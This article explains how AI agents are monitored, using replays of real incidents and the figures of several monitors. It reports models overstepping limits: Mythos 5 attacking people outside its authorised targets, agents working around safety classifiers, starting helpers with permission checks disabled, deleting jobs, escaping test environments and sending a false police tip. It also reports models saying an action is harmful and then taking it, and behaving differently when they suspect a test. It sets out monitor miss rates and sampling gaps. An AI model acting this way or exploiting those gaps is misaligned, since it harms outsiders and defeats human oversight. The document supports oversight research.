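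Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with the full set of clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 (12%). With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87% without that section and between about 4% and 30% with it. These ranges are far apart, so the added section clearly had an effect.

In Anthropic's replays, one clear line was enough to stop Mythos 5 from following its original route. The 16 clarifications may have failed here because of where they were placed. Anthropic put its line in the tool result directly before the model acted, while the institute's clarifications were spread through a long summary. That summary still contained a ranked list of next steps for the attack, so the model also had instructions to continue. The summary stated that the maintainers were outside the authorised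 targets, which makes the contrast with Opus 4.7 sharper, although the two models were working on different tasks.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 about the attack separately, without letting it continue the task. When the summary contained about four clarifications, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. Further clarifications made these answers more common but did not reduce the attacks. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked.

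The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The question may also have made the models think about harm, which they often didn't do on their own. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. An agent's correct answer in an interview is therefore weak evidence of how it will act during a task.

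In another test, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 attacks. The longer it pursued the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence is unlikely to explain this trend, because a model judge that saw only the tool calls and their results found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and supported one in a single run. The trend resembles one that Anthropic found in its own transcript, where the model admitted possible harm less often as it went on.

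To find out whether the problem was limited to one incident, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%.

### What could still mislead the researchers

Both investigations relied on simulated tool results, and a model that notices this may behave differently. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios that its tool results were fabricated, so the institute left it out of the main analysis of the incident replays. Mythos 5 considered that its tool results might be fabricated in only 9% of those replays. Newer models could also seem safer because they recognise that their conduct is being tested. The institute could not tell how much of the improvement in recent Claude models came from this.

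A replay also starts from the model's earlier actions. If these include misconduct, the model may continue it to stay consistent, even if it would have acted better from a fresh start. Anthropic checked this by running new simulated tests from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, so inherited misconduct can't be the whole explanation. But a model that was trying to provoke misbehaviour ran these tests, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. In all the harmful runs, the models also correctly treated something in the environment as fake.

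The starting transcript matters even more when researchers replay it with a different model. Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every replay from action 67 of the Mythos 5 run, but it almost never declined in replays from the point where the internal research model had begun to attack its neighbours. Replaying only one of these incidents would have given a very misleading picture of Opus 5.

Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic's researchers read some of what the graders flagged but could not check everything, and they trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. For action 67, for example, Mythos 5 went ahead with its plan on the next turn in about 77% of replays in one test, and acted outside the test environment within five turns in about 45% in another. The tests counted different acts, so neither figure is simply the rate of misconduct at that step.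 Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5, an Anthropic model, both to simulate the tools and to classify what the models did.

The four incidents include only seven runs, all security tests in which the prompt asked the model to attack something. The replays are good evidence about what influenced the models in those transcripts, but they don't show how often agents that serve customers misbehave.

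Anthropic was also studying its own product and chose which experiments to run and publish. It released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. The institute's work provides a partial outside check, because it found a similar mismatch between statements and conduct in a different incident. However, the two groups shared and discussed their findings.

A fuller check should come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers all four incidents and gives it wide access to transcripts and employees. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, though it has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied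 solely on the company's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The UK institute is also sharing the transcripts of its own incident with METR for an independent review.

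## When should a monitor judge one tool call, and when the whole conversation?

Replay can show the shop why its agent paid for the opened headphones, but by then the €60 is gone. To stop another such payment, the shop needs a live monitor, which checks a tool call before the software runs it and can block it. An after-the-fact monitor reads transcripts minutes or even months after the agent has acted. Live monitors usually judge single calls and after-the-fact monitors usually judge longer stretches, but when a monitor checks and how much it reads are separate choices.

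### Call 5 alone and beside call 3

A live monitor that reads only call 5, just before the payment, gets an order number and an amount of €60. The order exists and the amount matches the price, so nothing in the call is a reason to flag it.

The payment looks wrong to any monitor that can see call 3 and knows the shop's product classes. Call 3 was in the record before the money left, so the shop can catch the mistake without waiting for the conversation to end, but it has to give the live monitor the earlier steps and a list of product classes.

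Call 5 is a better place for the monitor to intervene than call 3 because call 5 is the first step that is hard to undo. Reading a page of rules at call 3 harms nobody, and the agent might still have corrected itself afterwards.

Some faults exist only once the conversation is over. If the agent promises a voucher and never sends it, no single call is wrong. Others appear only across many conversations, such as a customer who gets a small refund every week. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, describes real attacks in which people used compromised accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, so it plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, although some customers want it to keep none.

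| | Live check on call 5 | After-the-fact check on the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | Everything up to the payment | Also calls 6 and 7, later complaints and other conversations |
| Can prevent | This payment | Similar payments in future |
| Time to decide | As long as the customer will wait | Hours or days |
| Price of a false alarm | A customer waits for money they are owed | Someone reads a harmless transcript |

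Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that sells a monitor for coding agents called Watcher, decides which harms need a live check by whether a delay matters. *Announcing Watcher Live* explains that a monitor has to stop private data before it reaches the public internet, because nobody can reliably get it back. A security flaw in new code can wait until the code is reviewed before use. A monitor can catch an agent's exaggerated research results seconds or minutes later, which leaves time to use a more capable model. Apollo's list of harms that need a live check includes payments, so call 5 needs one.

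The shop could also hold every refund for an hour before releasing the money, which would give a slower monitor time to read the whole conversation and still prevent the payment.

### How much should a live check read?

Reading more of a conversation does not always make a check better. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user for approval before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages because the agent's arguments could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

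Anthropic tested the classifier with other selections of input, using dangerous actions from its own employees' sessions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The danger of a tool call is usually visible in the call itself, but a monitor needs the conversation to judge whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of the code.

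With the same inputs, a monitor at the shop would have the customer's message about the opened headphones, the argument "electronics" and the payment request. That is enough to catch the mistake if the monitor also has the product classes. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised the action, but the shop's customer wanted the refund, so the shop's monitor would have to check whether the shop allows it.

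Permission is harder to judge when one agent hands work to another, because the second agent's record shows only an instruction and actions that match it. Claude Code's auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the main agent hands work to a helper agent. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did and adds a warning for the main agent if something looks wrong. This review covers the whole run but comes too late to block any of the helper's actions.

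### How false alarms add up

When a monitor judges every call, false alarms add up over a conversation the way independent tool errors do. If it wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless calls, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation with n calls is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Harmless calls flagged | 7 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 46% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
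| 1% | 7% | 39.5% | 87% |
| 0.4% | 3% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 18% |

A monitor that gives one verdict per conversation can raise at most one false alarm in each, but it may have to detect a single bad payment in a very long transcript.

If false alarms cluster, as tool errors seem to, the true shares are lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of live sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, contained at least one denial. That figure includes justified denials, and sessions vary in length, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

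When misbehaviour is rare, most flags are false even if the monitor is accurate. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches 83% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. If 10 of 10,000 calls were harmful, a monitor with those rates would catch about eight of them and flag about 40 harmless calls, so only about one flag in six would be right. If just one call in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 50 would be right.

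The lower rate may be more realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. In a report on its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that during internal use the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic found this in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, though the figure excludes any cases the monitors missed.

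How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the denial and can try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of harmless calls, any three harmless calls in a row would all be denied about once in 16 million times. The rule combines verdicts on single calls into a judgement on the session, and chance alone will hardly ever trigger it. An agent that kept repeating the same harmless command could still trigger it.

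False alarms from an after-the-fact monitor take up staff time instead. If the shop's staff could review 50 flags a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce that many from 12,500 harmless calls, or only 250 conversations of 50 calls each.

### A second look at flagged calls

Auto mode reduces false alarms by checking suspicious calls twice. Fixed rules first let through calls that can do little damage, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. The classifier then quickly decides whether to flag each remaining call, favoring blocking when unsure. If it flags a call, it checks the same material again and reasons before deciding.

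| Test set | Error | After the quick check | After the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A second look can only clear calls that the quick check has flagged, so it removes false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check caught. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee had denied them or because they were flagged later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be more likely to miss.

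People who review a monitor's flags also mistake real problems for false alarms. In its August account of its safety work, Anthropic reported that automated monitors had flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. The faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Scoring severity from 1 to 10

Watcher Live, the part of Watcher that can block actions, scores each action from 1 (entirely harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation). The score depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects, whether anyone can reverse it and whether it makes the agent harder to supervise. On Apollo's scale, installing a common package that the task didn't mention scores 3, reading a file of passwords without needing to scores 5, and overwriting a shared code history that colleagues are using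 scores 7.

The operator chooses the score at which Watcher starts blocking. A bank may want a lower threshold than someone building a personal website. The score also takes into account what the agent is likely to do next. If an attacker's instructions have taken over an agent and it tries to read a password file, it hasn't leaked anything yet, but it probably will. A check on one call can therefore take into account where the whole run is heading, provided the monitor has access to the earlier steps.

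Like auto mode, Watcher works in stages. Applied to 10,000 actions, Apollo's figures for its own everyday traffic give roughly these numbers:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules approve or deny the action | 5,500 |
| A cheap, fast model scores the action | 4,500 |
| A stronger model takes a second look | 600 |
| Watcher blocks the action or asks the user | Fewer than 10 |

Apollo estimates that this adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time it takes. A cheaper version adds 1–3% to the cost but 8–12% to the time.

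Apollo tested Watcher on a set of 1,965 tool calls, which it made by inserting failures of known severity into real transcripts. Watcher flagged 92.9% of the failures that scored 8 to 10 and none of the harmless calls that scored 1 to 3. All the failures it missed in the 8 to 10 range scored 8.

These headline figures leave out levels 4 to 7, where the shop's refund may belong. Apollo's level 4 includes a policy violation with limited effects that leaves the user some cleanup. Watcher's default threshold is 6, so it might let a €60 refund through. The shop could lower the threshold or write a separate rule for payments.

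Severity scores can also help with past transcripts. Apollo Research's monitoring researchers, whose work is listed in *AI Agent Monitoring*, use the same scale to score full transcripts. If the shop's staff can read only 50 transcripts a week, they could start with those with the highest scores.

### Are the monitors better than people?

Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval in a controlled study. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

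The testers were working in a test environment, so mistakes mattered less to them than to someone working on their own code. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that they don't read them closely either. Anthropic also examined live sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

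An outside test was much less favourable. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a repost of the study on besthub.dev, describes 128 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.6, now an older model. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded what the agent was allowed to do (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (19.8%). Only 160 of the 253 actions were of a kind that auto mode sends to its classifier, so its rules let some forbidden actions through unchecked. Among those 160, auto mode still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones.

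Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. Apollo tested it for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts, and after the repairs, auto mode missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Miss rates ranging from 7% to 81% show that the result depends strongly on which dangerous actions a test includes. The shop would therefore need to test a monitor on the refunds its own rules forbid.

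### Transcripts that no monitor reads

An accurate monitor is of little use for traffic that it never reads. In the account by ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report gives these rates for the after-the-fact monitor that reads both what goes into the model and what comes out:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Tool calls with a potential impact, from common coding agents | 25% |
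| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

Another monitor reads only the model's output. It covers all output with extended reasoning from common agent programs, and 5% of such output from other sources that shows signs of tool use. A further stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers.

If a run contains 20 harmful calls, a monitor that reads a random 25% of calls will almost certainly read at least one of them, while a monitor that reads 0.2% has about a 4% chance. If the run contains only one harmful call, like the shop's refund, the chance equals the sampling rate. According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic monitored at 0.2%.

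The report also describes a case that no monitor covered. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned of this only because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. Live controls that Anthropic has since added would very likely have prevented the agent from skipping the permission checks.

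In August, Anthropic also introduced a live monitor for its security tests. If a model tries to break out of the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests finished. By September, its after-the-fact monitoring covered nearly all internal use of agents.

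Anthropic then ran its monitors on the transcripts of the security-test incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. An after-the-fact monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, compared with about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning, though it would have caught the other two incidents.

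### A search through 481 million transcripts

A company that already knows what kind of problem it is looking for can also search old transcripts in two stages. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent for the search, which found three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that were connected to the internet. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained the fourth incident.

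The gap was in the choice of transcripts, so a better judge would not have closed it. Anthropic therefore searched a much broader set of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

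The first scan made the search affordable by cutting the number of transcripts to read from 481 million to 9.2 million. At about two cents each, roughly what Sharma and colleagues paid to check a customer-service transcript, that would have cut the cost from nearly $10 million to about $180,000. Anthropic's real costs were probably different, since its transcripts vary in length. False alarms still had to be rare, because people could not have checked many of them. If Claude had wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the 9.2 million, people would have had more than 9,000 extra transcripts to read.

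The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that misses one in five such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. The first scan also discarded every transcript without signs of internet access, so the search could have missed serious misbehaviour that stayed inside a test environment. Most of the transcripts came from tests and training, so four in 481 million is not an incident rate for agents that serve customers.

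The shop could search its own records in the same way. A simple program could select every conversation where the agent paid a refund and the customer used a word such as "opened" or "worn". A model judge given the product classes could then read only those conversations.

### How long problems went unnoticed

In the Mythos 5 incident, the repository that hosted the harmful package removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. A monitor that read transcripts once a day would have been too late to protect any of them.

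Anthropic took far longer than a day to notice the incidents. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts two days later. The earliest of the three incidents it found had happened in April, about three months before. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. A fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, about seven months later. Most of the delay came from not looking, since Anthropic needed only a week to find and publish the first three incidents once it started its review.

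On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

On 18 July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

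The shop's refund looks wrong only beside the earlier steps, whereas the false tip, an invented statement to a murder investigation, looks alarming on its own. A monitor that also read the instructions might accept the tip, because filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that contains one. A live check on anything sent to an outside website could have stopped the tip before it reached the police. After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
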